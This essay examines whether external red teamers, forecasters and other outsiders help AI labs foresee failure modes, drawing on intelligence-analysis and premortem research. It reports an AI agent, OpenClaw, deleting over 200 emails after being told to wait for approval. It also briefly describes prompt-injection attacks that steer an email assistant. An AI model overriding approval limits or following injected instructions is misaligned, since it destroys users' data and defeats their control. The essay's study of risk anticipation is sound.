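# Does bringing in outsiders improve how AI labs anticipate failure modes?

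## What counts as an outsider, and how to tell whether they helped

Many AI companies ask outsiders to help them work out how their systems could do harm before the harm happens. They invite specialists to attack a new model before its release, let evaluation organisations test it, offer rewards to anyone who reports a flaw, and consult forecasters and members of the public about what may go wrong later. A failure mode is a specific way in which an AI system, or the organisation running it, can cause harm or stop working as intended. Anticipating one means naming it, or judging how likely it is, before it has caused harm in use. Whether outsiders make companies better at this is less settled than the popularity of the practice suggests. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review produced with the help of more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write only that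 people "often" consider risk analysis more likely to find risks when it includes independent review. They also write that there is limited evidence that AI risk management works in practice.

Suppose a lab is about to give its AI assistant access to users' email. The assistant will read incoming messages, file or delete them, draft replies, and send some of those replies itself. Such products are already disputed. The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data* reports that Google announced new controls on how AI assistants access Gmail two days before Thanksgiving 2026, and that business customers and developers complained.

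The lab's staff know what the assistant can do inside an account, so they think of technical failures. A security engineer would think of a stranger who knows only a user's email address and sends a message written to steer the assistant. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025), a paper on such attacks, starts from this attacker and points out that the assistant's permissions limit the damage. A fraud investigator would ask how a thief who has already got into an account could make money from an assistant that knows which invoices are due and can write in the owner's style. A forecaster would look up how often earlier products that could delete things deleted the wrong ones, and estimate how many inboxes per million the assistant will wreck in its first month, though she might name no new failure. An ordinary user knows who is in her inbox, such as a former husband and the employer she is planning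 to leave.

Google Buzz is an earlier case of ordinary users objecting to something a company had not anticipated. In February 2010 Google added Buzz, a social network, to Gmail. The US consumer regulator, the FTC, later alleged that Google had not properly told users that Buzz would by default make public the people they emailed most. Thousands complained, and the contacts included ex-spouses, patients, students and employers. Google had tested Buzz on its roughly 20,000 employees but skipped its usual trial with their friends and family, according to eWeek's *Google Buzz Privacy Backlash Not Anticipated, Google Says*. The EFF, a digital-rights group, described the employees as sophisticated power users, and Princeton CITP's *Google Buzzkill* (2010) argued that a more diverse set of testers would probably have raised the problem. That is plausible, but Google never ran the wider trial, so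 nobody knows what those testers would have noticed.

### Four things in one word

An outsider is someone who takes part in a risk exercise but isn't employed by the organisation whose system is being examined. People often also use the word to imply expertise the staff lack, a different viewpoint, or distance from the system, but this definition requires none of these. A person can have one of these traits without the others, as a few people who might look at the email assistant show.

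| Person | On the payroll | Expertise | Viewpoint | Access to the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security engineer at the lab | Yes | Attacks on AI systems | The product team's, more or less | Code, logs, early versions |
| The engineer's brother, trying it at home | No | None that bears on it | Partly his own | The product as users see it |
| Security specialist on contract | No | Attacks on AI systems | Often close to the engineer's | Whatever the contract allows |
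| Fraud investigator at a bank | No | Payment fraud | That of thieves and their victims | Perhaps only a description |
| Former nurse on the lab's support desk | Yes | Patient confidentiality | Far from the engineers' | The product as users see it |

A lab can sometimes find a different viewpoint among its own staff. A former nurse who works there may add a good deal, while an outside contractor may add little that the lab's engineer would not have thought of. Counting outside participants therefore doesn't show that a lab got a different viewpoint.

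Expertise does not guarantee foresight either. Summer Yue directs alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend) at Meta Superintelligence Labs. In February 2026 she connected an AI agent called OpenClaw to her main inbox. It had behaved well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, according to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions, wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), and she had told it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval. In the main inbox it deleted more than 200 emails, and she had to run to her computer to stop it. She called it a "rookie mistake", 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox* reports.

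Outsiders also vary in how independent they are of the organisation's pay, approval and assumptions. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company's outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, and it offers them payment that never depends on the result. Some decline the payment. These terms leave assessors fairly independent of OpenAI's pay but much less independent of its approval. Independence from assumptions is harder to write into a contract, but it depends partly on the choice of method. In its report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes assessors who check a developer's own tests from those who bring their own.

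### What outsiders might add, and what might stop them

The most obvious reason to bring in outsiders is that they may notice problems the staff miss. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, value external testers for their knowledge of regional politics, culture, law and medicine. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, also divide the work by expertise, with technical people looking for weaknesses in the model, policy experts for conflicts with regulation, and specialists in a field for effects on the people in it. But outsiders who do not know the system waste effort on it. A fraud investigator, for example, may spend an afternoon on a payment feature the lab has already dropped, and never hear about the process that files mail overnight. Ahmad and colleagues note that internal teams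 generally make the initial choice of what to test, since they know how the model was developed and have seen the early results. This saves time, but it also means that outsiders start with the areas insiders chose.

Outsiders might also judge likelihood better, because they have no launch date to defend. But ten outsiders who have read the same papers as the staff, and talk to the same people, will tend to be wrong in the same direction, which limits how much averaging their estimates helps. If each person's estimate has error variance σ², and any two people's errors have correlation ρ, then the average of *n* estimates has error variance σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*]. Averaging ten estimates cuts the variance to 10 percent of σ² if the errors are uncorrelated, but only to 55 percent if the correlation is 0.5. At that correlation, adding more people can't bring it below 50 percent.

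Freedom to report bad news also matters. An employee who says a launch should wait may risk a bonus or a promotion. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence, said in a talk described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". An outsider who hopes to be invited back has a milder form of the employee's problem. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a survey of gaps in current practice, describes assessments that were called external although the developer had picked the assessor, paid for the work and set its scope, and might have been able to veto the publication of bad results.

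Finally, outsiders might make the company act. A warning that customers or regulators may also hear about is harder to set aside than an internal memo, but the company can still do so. Majumdar and colleagues write that after a finding, someone must track it, rank it against the others, fix it, and check that the fix has not broken something else, or the exercise becomes "performative". They add that an organisation need not address every risk its testers identify, so a finding left alone may reflect a reasonable decision, though from outside the company this looks the same as neglect.

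### Yield, novelty, validity and uptake

Suppose a group of outsiders spends 100 hours on the email assistant and reports 40 failure modes. Thirty are real, but the staff had already listed 24 of those. That leaves six new ones, and the lab changes the product because of two. In a press release, the lab could truthfully report either 40 findings or two.

Yield is the number of valid failure modes an exercise finds for a given effort, here 30 per 100 hours. The best way to measure it is an experiment that assigns people to groups at random and gives every group the same system, hours and instructions. Judges then check the answers without knowing which group wrote them.

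Novelty is the share of those findings that insiders did not already have, here six in 30. Measuring it requires one list from the staff and one from the outsiders. The staff must write theirs before the outsiders begin, because afterwards almost anything sounds familiar. Few companies have a reason to do this. If both lists survive, a technique called capture-recapture can use their overlap to estimate how many items neither group found.

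Validity means whether what people foresaw turned out to be real, and how to test it depends on the kind of claim. Someone else can try to reproduce a flaw in a running system. Researchers can score a forecast's probability once the outcome is known. Hazards in a system that nobody has built yet are harder to test, because a lab that takes a warning seriously removes the evidence that the warning was right. Bengio and colleagues caution that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, particularly when the testers had little access or few resources.

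Uptake is whether the organisation acted on a finding. Experiments are of little use for measuring it. The researcher has to trace each finding through documents, which the company usually holds, to a change in the product or a recorded decision to change nothing.

### Ten outsiders against ten more insiders

Nearly any group of people who look hard at a system will find something, so if ten outsiders find failure modes, that is little evidence that outsiders in particular help. The useful comparison is to give ten outsiders and ten additional insiders the same time and brief, and see which group adds more to what the lab already has.

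An invented case shows how far the two comparisons can differ. The email assistant has 50 failure modes that engineers are good at spotting and ten that they are bad at spotting. Each insider has a 30 percent chance of spotting any one of the 50 and a 1 percent chance of spotting any one of the ten. Each outsider has a 10 percent chance of spotting any one of the 60, and everyone works separately. Ten insiders will find between 49 and 50 of the 60 on average. Adding ten outsiders brings in about 6.8 more, while adding ten more insiders would bring in about 2.2, so about 4.6 of the outsiders' finds come from their being outsiders. They add about five more than extra insiders would among the ten failure modes that engineers are bad at spotting, and slightly fewer among the other 50.

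The result depends on the outsiders knowing enough. If they spend most of their hours learning how the assistant works, and their chance of spotting any given failure mode drops from 10 percent to 2 percent as a result, they add only 1.9 and the lab would have done slightly better with its own people.

Giving staff and outsiders the same instructions matters as much as giving them the same hours. Bengio and colleagues note that the instructions, the number of rounds of attack and the tools available can change what testers find. If a lab tells its staff to check five listed dangers but lets outsiders try anything they like, the outsiders may well find more unexpected failures, and the instructions could account for the whole difference.

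### Rating known risks and finding unknown ones

Risk-management standards separate identifying a risk from analysing it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* quotes the international definition of identification as "finding, recognising and describing risks", and treats analysis, which establishes how large a risk is, as a later stage. A panel that puts a probability on "a stranger's message makes the assistant leak private mail" is analysing a risk that somebody has already written down. Identification would include noticing that the assistant's helpful summary, read aloud in a shared kitchen, could tell a violent partner about an appointment with a lawyer.

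Discussions of AI blur the distinction between rating risks and finding them, so evidence about rating gets offered as evidence about finding. Bengio and colleagues list forecasting as a method for identifying risks, but the use they give for it is comparing how likely various economic outcomes are. An excellent record of answering set questions doesn't show whether someone can think of new ones. This distinction has started to appear in assessments of company policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades safety frameworks, the published policies in which companies say which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. It gave one developer 10 percent for open-ended testing by third parties. The developer had described a strong network of outside experts but had not committed to a process for finding new kinds of risk.

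Companies mostly bring in outsiders through three formats, each of which leans towards one side of this distinction. In a risk workshop, people who know the system go through it part by part and ask what could go wrong, often using a list of prompts so that they don't skip the dull parts. One established method applies words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each step. For the email assistant, "no" would raise the case where it sends an email without confirmation, and "more" the case where it emails more people than the user meant. Workshops are meant to find risks, though many end by scoring them.

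An external red team is a group from outside the company that searches a system for ways to make it fail or do harm. The company decides which version the team tests and how it reports its findings. According to Ahmad and colleagues, testers looking for new risks often get open-ended instructions, while more structured campaigns set the subjects and imagined attackers in advance, so a red team can be doing either kind of testing, depending on its instructions.

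In a foresight exercise, participants work from a description of the future, usually without access to the system. They write scenarios, answer questionnaires in rounds, or estimate the probability of events. Writing scenarios can reveal a danger nobody had listed, whereas a probability question can only assess one that its author had already thought of.

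## Intelligence agencies: techniques for challenging analysts, and the outside panel of 1976

Intelligence agencies have worried for decades about experts who all share the same wrong assumption. They have tried making their existing analysts follow procedures that challenge their conclusions, and they have tried bringing in outsiders who hold a different view. Researchers have tested the procedures far more often than the use of outsiders.

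The procedures spread after an intelligence failure over Iraq. In October 2002 US agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the invasion of March 2003, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. Part of the agencies' case had rested on an informant, code-named Curveball, who had made up his account of working on biological weapons. A popular explanation for the error was confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and trust evidence that fits what one already believes. In 2004 Congress passed a law that required analysts to use structured analytic techniques, step-by-step procedures meant to make them state their assumptions and consider alternatives. Such methods had been largely optional until then, as Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami explain in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*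 (2018).

### Three techniques, step by step

Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, devised the best known of these techniques, the analysis of competing hypotheses. Suppose an analyst in 2001 wants to know why Iraq is buying high-strength aluminium tubes. She writes the possible explanations, such as uranium centrifuges and artillery rockets, across the top of a grid and lists the evidence down the side. She rates how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, from −2 for highly inconsistent to 2 for highly consistent. Evidence that fits both equally well, such as Iraq's secrecy about the purchase, doesn't help her choose between them, so she may strike it out. She then adds up only the negative ratings for each explanation, and the one with the least evidence against it ranks as the most likely. Finally, she checks how much the ranking depends on a few pieces of evidence and notes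 what future evidence would change her mind.

Ignoring the positive ratings can give odd results. Mandel and colleagues give an example with five pieces of evidence, in which one hypothesis is rated 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and its rival 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. The rival wins because its negative ratings total −1 rather than −2, although four of the five pieces strongly support the first hypothesis and almost nothing supports the rival. Mandel and colleagues suspect that the rule comes from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that evidence can refute a general law but never prove it. A single black swan refutes "all swans are white", but few single facts could refute "Iran is developing a nuclear weapon".

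In structured brainstorming, a facilitator asks a group a question, such as how a particular government might lose power. The facilitator asks for as many answers as possible and forbids criticism. In some versions, people first write their ideas down in silence. The group then sorts the ideas into themes and picks the ones that deserve study.

In devil's advocacy, a manager picks someone to argue against a conclusion the group has already reached, whether or not that person agrees with it. The advocate looks for assumptions nobody has checked and evidence that doesn't fit, then makes the strongest case for a different answer. The group has to reply, and either changes its conclusion or keeps it with better reasons.

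### What the agencies got from them

The agencies adopted these techniques without finding out whether they worked. In a 2016 pilot study from the research institute RAND, *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce found that none of the agencies whose staff they interviewed routinely measured how the techniques affected the quality of analysis. They also read 63 intelligence papers and found explicit use of a technique in 18: six of 29 CIA assessments, four of 14 papers from the National Intelligence Council, and eight of 20 from the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency.

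The papers that used no technique mostly described one outcome and assumed that present trends would continue. Those that used one covered a broader range of outcomes and implications. In one of them, analysts from several agencies supposed that a harmful event had happened and worked out what could have caused it, much as people do in a premortem of a plan. But the most common technique in the sample was writing alternative scenarios, which naturally makes a paper cover more outcomes. Analysts also chose when to use a technique, so the two sets of papers may have differed in other ways. Artner and colleagues did not examine whether either set was more accurate.

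Many analysts said that the techniques took too long. Stephen Coulthart surveyed 80 analysts at one US agency for his dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, and found that one in three never used the techniques. Time pressure had no significant relation to use. Trained analysts, and those who thought the techniques valuable, used them more.

Mandel and colleagues tested the competing hypotheses technique on 50 British intelligence analysts, who had 14 months' experience on average. A randomly chosen half learned the technique and had to use it, while the others worked however they liked. All had to judge which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They were told each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 features, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe. From this information, the researchers could calculate the correct probabilities,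 including 46 percent for the Conda tribe and 31 percent for the Dengo.

The analysts without the technique were slightly more accurate. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, examined the same 50 people's written work. Nine of 25 trained analysts picked the most likely tribe, compared with eight of the 24 untrained analysts who gave an answer. Guessing would have produced about six correct answers in each group. The training made analysts more thorough, with 23 considering all 12 features, compared with 17 in the untrained group. But only three of the trained analysts used the tribes' shares of the population, compared with 13 of the untrained. The technique has no step for using these shares, a flaw that the National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) had already pointed out.

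Simple arithmetic helped much more, and it required no outsiders or training. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's four probabilities so that they added up to 100 percent, then averaged them across analysts, which reduced the average error by 61 percent.

The analysts received all four hypotheses with their instructions, so the experiment tested how well they rated known possibilities, not whether they could find new ones.

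### Why reviewers disagree

Coulthart also reviewed research on 12 techniques, using a random sample of more than 2,000 studies. He found moderate to strong evidence for brainstorming, devil's advocacy and the analysis of competing hypotheses. A 2023 review of the same three techniques supported the first two but found no support for the analysis of competing hypotheses. Other reviewers found six experiments on that technique and concluded that, as a whole, it has little or no benefit and may do harm.

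This is partly because the experiment with British analysts came out after Coulthart's review. Earlier researchers had also mostly measured confirmation bias, which can fall without a person getting more answers right. Their experiments were small, too. Lehner and colleagues (2008) tested 24 people and found that the technique reduced confirmation bias among those with no experience of analysis, but not among those with experience, who had shown less of it to begin with. On these grounds, Mandel and colleagues call Coulthart's favourable verdict unwarranted.

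The technique also has several steps, and some may be more useful than others. Coulthart found that weighing the evidence seemed to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis, and his experiment with 21 graduate students supported this. If so, filling in the grid could be useful even though counting only the negative ratings is a mistake. The case against competing hypotheses calls for caution too, because much of it comes from one circle of researchers. David Mandel, a Canadian defence scientist, co-wrote both papers on the British analysts and one of the critical reviews.

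Five people brainstorming in a room will produce more ideas than one person alone, but usually fewer than five people who work separately and then merge their lists, with duplicates removed. In 1987, the psychologists Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe traced much of this loss to people having to wait their turn to speak. Coulthart likewise concluded that working face to face reduces creativity. This is a good reason for a risk workshop to collect everyone's written list before the discussion starts.

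Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, David Mandel and Philip Tetlock raised two broader objections in 2018. First, they argued that the techniques are designed as if biases ran in only one direction. Trainers warn analysts against overconfidence, for example, but an analyst who is already too cautious will get worse by following that advice. Mandel and Alan Barnes had found that analysts' strategic forecasts were underconfident, and that making the probabilities more extreme removed much of the error.

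Their other objection is that the techniques add noise, meaning random scatter in people's judgements, because analysts can interpret each vague step differently. For example, analysts are told to rate how "consistent" a piece of evidence is with a hypothesis. One may estimate how likely a secret purchase would be if Iraq were building centrifuges, and give a high figure. Another may estimate how likely it is that Iraq is building centrifuges, given a secret purchase, and give a much lower one. In the British experiment, only one of the 25 trained analysts applied the scoring rule consistently, compared with four of the nine untrained analysts whose scoring Dhami and colleagues could judge.

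Practitioners reply that the techniques were never meant only to improve accuracy. Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, argues that they make reasoning easier to see and leave a record that others can review later. Heuer and his co-author Randolph Pherson responded similarly to two experiments in which Tetlock found that writing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. They said agencies write scenarios to set out several possible futures, not to make predictions. Defenders also note that the experiments mostly test individuals working alone, whereas agencies designed many of the techniques for groups.

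These are fair points about what the experiments left out, and a written record of assumptions is useful to whoever has to check them. Gustafson also claims that the techniques reduce the risk of catastrophic misjudgement, but that needs separate evidence about results. In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) want agencies to bring the techniques closer to forecasting methods, which would at least produce probabilities that somebody could score.

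### Can an insider play the outsider's part?

An organisation can use a devil's advocate, one of its own people asked to disagree, as a substitute for an outsider. This is easier to arrange because nobody needs a new contract or new access to confidential material.

Having a devil's advocate is better than having no disagreement at all. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision*, report that past research found groups did better with a devil's advocate than with an expert's advice that nobody argued against. In *Uncovering hidden profiles* (2013), Waddell, Roberto and Yoon studied teams whose members each held different facts and had to pool them to find the best option. Teams with a devil's advocate made better decisions than teams that simply talked, but they also had more personal conflict, which might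 make a good decision harder to carry out.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether assigned disagreement works as well as sincere disagreement. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) contains her account of the first experiment. Each participant believed she was discussing a compensation case with three other people, but the researchers had written the others' arguments in advance. Two of the others agreed with the participant that the compensation should be low. In some groups, the third argued for a high figure. Participants learned either that this was the person's true opinion or that the experimenter had asked for it. The arguments were identical, so only the sincerity differed. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case.

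Those who had faced a devil's advocate mainly thought of further support for their original view. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers followed up in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001) by counting and grading the solutions people came up with. They compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion matched the assigned position, one whose real opinion contradicted it, and one whose opinion nobody knew. The sincere dissenter did better than all three. Surprisingly, even the advocate who agreed with the assigned position did worse, although the group knew that this person meant it. Being told to argue seems to have been enough to weaken the effect. In an interview for Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

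German researchers found much the same in experiments on how groups look for information. In one, 201 employees and managers worked in groups of three. In some groups all three had privately preferred the same option, and in others they had disagreed. Some groups of each kind also had a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than the advocate to stop people looking only for information that supported their choice. Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) drew the same conclusion from their wider research, but added that devil's advocates still helped. In a study by Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, groups with both mixed opinions and a devil's advocate were less inclined to keep putting money into a losing option.

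None of the dissenters in these experiments came from outside an organisation. They had an effect because they disagreed, or because others believed they did. A lab's support manager who sincerely thinks an email assistant should never send messages without asking may help a risk workshop more than a colleague assigned to argue the other side. A consultant who privately agrees with the staff but is contracted to challenge them is in much the same position as the devil's advocate.

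Most of the studies varied only the procedure. Those that varied the participants did so by opinion or experience, and none compared an agency's employees with outsiders.

| Study | What differed between the groups | Did the kind of participant differ? |
|---|---|---|
| Artner and colleagues | Whether a paper used a technique | Not by design |
| Mandel and colleagues, Dhami and colleagues | Training in competing hypotheses | No |
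| Lehner and colleagues | Use of competing hypotheses | Yes, by experience of analysis |
| Convertino and colleagues | Mix of beliefs, with the same technique throughout | Yes, by belief |
| *Uncovering hidden profiles* | Devil's advocate or free discussion | No |
| Nemeth and colleagues | Sincere or assigned dissent | Only in the dissenter's sincerity |
| The experiment with 201 employees and managers | Mix of opinions, and use of a devil's advocate | Yes, by opinion |

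Convertino and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of changing who is in the group. By Dhami and colleagues' account, nine groups of three students all used a shared version of the competing hypotheses technique. Every group showed confirmation bias, but it was stronger in groups whose members had started with similar beliefs. With only nine groups, that difference could easily be due to chance.

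### Team B

In 1976 the US government had outsiders compete with its own analysts on the same question, using the same secret evidence. Two years earlier the strategist Albert Wohlstetter had argued that in the 1960s the US repeatedly underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would build. A board of private citizens that advised the president on intelligence then asked for a competing assessment. CIA director William Colby turned the idea down in 1975, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, accepted it.

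Bush's agency set up three outside panels to study Soviet air defences against low-flying aircraft, the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and what the Soviet Union was trying to achieve with its nuclear forces. The name Team B came to mean the third panel, led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia. The government's analysts were Team A.

The organisers picked the members of Pipes's panel because they already took a darker view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did, and the panel openly said so in its report. They also had government experience. Daniel Graham had recently run the Defense Intelligence Agency, and Paul Nitze, one of the advisers, had been deputy secretary of defense. They had plenty of expertise and, as outsiders to the CIA's estimates, a good deal of independence from the agency's assumptions, but they were much less independent of their own assumptions, which they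 had argued for in public for years.

Team B concluded that the official estimates were badly wrong about Soviet intentions. In its view, the analysts focused too much on counting weapons and assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. The panel believed that Soviet leaders wanted the ability to fight and win such a war, and might expect to gain military superiority within about ten years. When the two teams met that autumn, relatively junior CIA analysts had to defend their work against some of the best-known names in the field. The panel's findings reached the newspapers before the end of the year.

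Some of Team B's claims were wrong or poorly supported. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but there were around 235. It found no evidence that the Soviet navy had a working way to detect submarines without using sound, yet suggested that the navy might have deployed one anyway. In 1983 the CIA concluded that Soviet spending on new weapons had hardly grown since 1976, the year Team B warned of an unrelenting build-up.

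The official estimates were also wrong, and in the same direction. A 1989 CIA review of its estimates from 1974 to 1986 found that they had consistently exaggerated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its nuclear forces. The agency's estimates had been too low in the 1960s but were too high by the time the panel met. The organisers had chosen members to correct the earlier mistake, so the panel pushed the estimates further from the truth. Chang and colleagues' objection to warning about bias in only one direction applies equally to choosing panel members.

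Pipes defended the exercise for the rest of his life. He argued that a panel that shared the CIA's assumptions would have been pointless, since the government already had that opinion, and that Team B's job was to make the opposing case as strongly as it could. He also thought that Team B's main contribution concerned Soviet military doctrine, and that critics who focused on bomber numbers had missed it. Warsaw Pact plans that came out after the Cold War give him some support, because they call for the early and heavy use of nuclear weapons in Europe. The plans don't show that anyone wanted to start a nuclear war, but they fit poorly with the idea that Soviet generals thought only about deterrence.

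His argument is a good reason to treat Team B as a sincere advocate, the kind Nemeth's experiments support, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to use the panel's conclusion as an estimate. Suppose a panel would report that a danger is greater than believed 95 percent of the time when this is true, and 90 percent of the time when it is false. Someone who thought it 50 percent likely that the danger was greater should raise that to only about 51 percent after hearing such a report. The panel's reasons may still be valuable, because other people can check them one by one.

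An AI lab faces the same choice when it decides which outsiders to invite. If it invites only people known to think its product dangerous, it will probably hear about dangers its staff had dismissed, but it will learn very little from their overall alarm, just as it would from the reassurance of a group made up only of people who like the product. A Senate subcommittee that examined the 1976 exercise complained two years later that Team B had represented only one part of the range of expert opinion. Nobody had appointed a second panel, known for thinking the CIA too pessimistic, to work from the same evidence. Comparing the two reports would have shown how much of Team B's conclusion came from the evidence and how much from the choice of members.

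## Premortem experiments and risk workshops at AI companies

A premortem asks everyone in the room to find problems with a plan, whereas devil's advocacy gives that job to one person. Klein (2007) described the steps in *Performing a Project Premortem*. After the team hears the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Over the next few minutes, each person independently writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, including those they would normally be too polite to mention. Starting with the project manager, each person in turn reads out one reason that nobody has given yet, and the leader keeps going round the room until every reason has been shared. Afterwards, the project manager reviews the reasons and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

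One of Klein's examples is a project to give better software to military air-campaign planners. A team member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting wrote that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. At another company, an executive pointed out that the team had too little time to prepare for a corporate review, a problem nobody had raised in a 90-minute meeting.

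In both cases somebody on the team already knew about the problem, and the premortem got them to say it. That is valuable, but people usually expect a different benefit from outsiders. An outsider would not have known about the laptops, but might help with problems that nobody on the team knows about. Klein gives no examples of such problems.

### Where the 30 percent comes from

Klein cites one study, from 1989, in which Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington asked people for reasons why an event might happen. Those who imagined that it had already happened gave about 30 percent more reasons than those who only considered that it might. *The premortem*, a short review of the evidence, notes that the researchers did not assess whether the reasons were good.

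Klein wrote that imagining the event "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". The word "correctly" turns a finding about how many reasons people list into one about how many they get right. Someone who lists 13 reasons instead of ten has produced 30 percent more, even if the extra three are wrong. Others repeated the mistake. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a guide from a group of contractors at US nuclear sites, attaches Klein's article and cites it for a gain of "up to 30%" in the ability to identify risks.

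### What later experiments measured

Elizabeth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the whole premortem technique in 2010. They gave 178 university students a plan for a lockdown during an outbreak of H1N1 flu and had them evaluate it in one of five ways. Students who did a premortem lost about twice as much confidence in the plan as those who listed pros and cons, or only cons. Their confidence also recovered the most once they had thought of solutions. Lowering confidence is useful if a team is overconfident, but nobody knew whether the plan would have worked, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the lower confidence was more accurate.

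A premortem may also draw attention to the wrong causes. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports four studies of 2,345 people who predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Imagining failure made people less confident, but they tended to blame things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, rather than their own skill or effort. They were no more likely to do anything to improve their results. The team behind an email assistant might likewise write "hackers attacked us" when the more useful answer is "we gave it permission to delete things". An outsider has less reason to protect the team, but these studies did not test whether outsiders would identify causes differently, because participants judged only their own prospects.

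In the first of a set of experiments from 2017, 52 army cadets worked in teams on six field exercises, which they had to plan under time pressure. Teams that used a premortem made fewer errors than with the standard military way of checking a plan, were less inclined to fixate on one approach, and took no longer. This is some of the best evidence for the technique because the researchers could count what went wrong when the teams carried out their plans. In the second experiment, 72 people working individually did either a premortem or a worst-case exercise on a plan for an engineering task. The two groups gave different kinds of reasons the plan might fail, but the number of reasons did not differ significantly. In a third experiment, with 82 people and a more complex plan, the premortem did produce more reasons.

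Gallop and Bischoff (2016) came closest to checking whether people foresaw real problems. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. All the teams received the same plan to upgrade a torpedo that exploded on contact so that it would also explode near its target. Each team had 45 minutes to list risks and suggest changes. Senior academics scored the risks for creativity and plausibility without knowing which technique each team had used.

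The plan came from a real project, so the judges also knew which rare and serious problems had surprised the original engineers. The premortem teams named more of these problems. They also produced more risks that scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility, and suggested better changes. *How to Catch a Black Swan*, Gallop's dissertation, reports that the premortem was superior in three of the hypothesis tests. The study had at most 25 teams and only one scenario, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Still, the design is worth copying. An AI lab could give people the original plan for a failed product, such as Google Buzz, and see who names the failure, as long as they don't recognise the product.

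None of these experiments compared insiders with outsiders. The students and engineers all judged somebody else's plan, while the cadets judged their own. The researchers never added outsiders to some teams and not others.

Practitioners sometimes add outsiders to premortems. EFCOG recommends inviting a "wild card", an experienced person with no direct connection to the project. Its guide reviews 39 premortems at the Savannah River nuclear site, which took about three hours each and produced 1,232 risks in total. Of the 425 risks that ended up in projects' official registers, 313 came from premortems and the rest from later reviews. That share partly reflects timing, because the premortems came first and were credited with all the obvious risks. The guide doesn't report how many risks the wild cards named, although the facilitators took one risk from each person in turn and could easily have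 recorded this.

Miller, a co-author of a paper for the Atlantic Council, recalls leading an outside red team that reviewed US military concepts between 2002 and 2007. He writes that in a couple of dozen reviews, the red team and the officials who had requested them always learned something new from a premortem. That is encouraging, but the officials might also have learned something new from a premortem run by their own staff.

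### What AI companies promise to look for

A company could commit in its safety framework to having outsiders look for unknown risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessors at SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ran from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

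No company scored above 10 percent for finding unknown risks, a part of the assessment that gives credit for open-ended red teaming, including by third parties. Amazon and G42 mentioned that red teaming might turn up new risks, and NVIDIA that it might test for "emerging risks", but none described a process for finding them. All companies also scored 10 percent or less for using red-team findings to update their accounts of how harm could happen. Most of the frameworks cover two to four named dangers, typically drawn from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control over AI. These categories don't cover harms such as an email assistant giving a woman's new address to her former husband.

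The scores measure only what companies promise in their frameworks, and a company may do more than it promises. Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in 2022, but the assessors looked only at frameworks, partly because a research paper may describe something the company has since stopped doing. Frameworks also deal with catastrophes, so a search for everyday failures could well take place elsewhere in the company. A California law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise little. The scores are also becoming outdated, since Anthropic replaced the assessed version of its framework in February 2026. SaferAI disclosed a conflict of interest in scoring G42, whose framework it had helped write.

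### A workshop at OpenAI's offices

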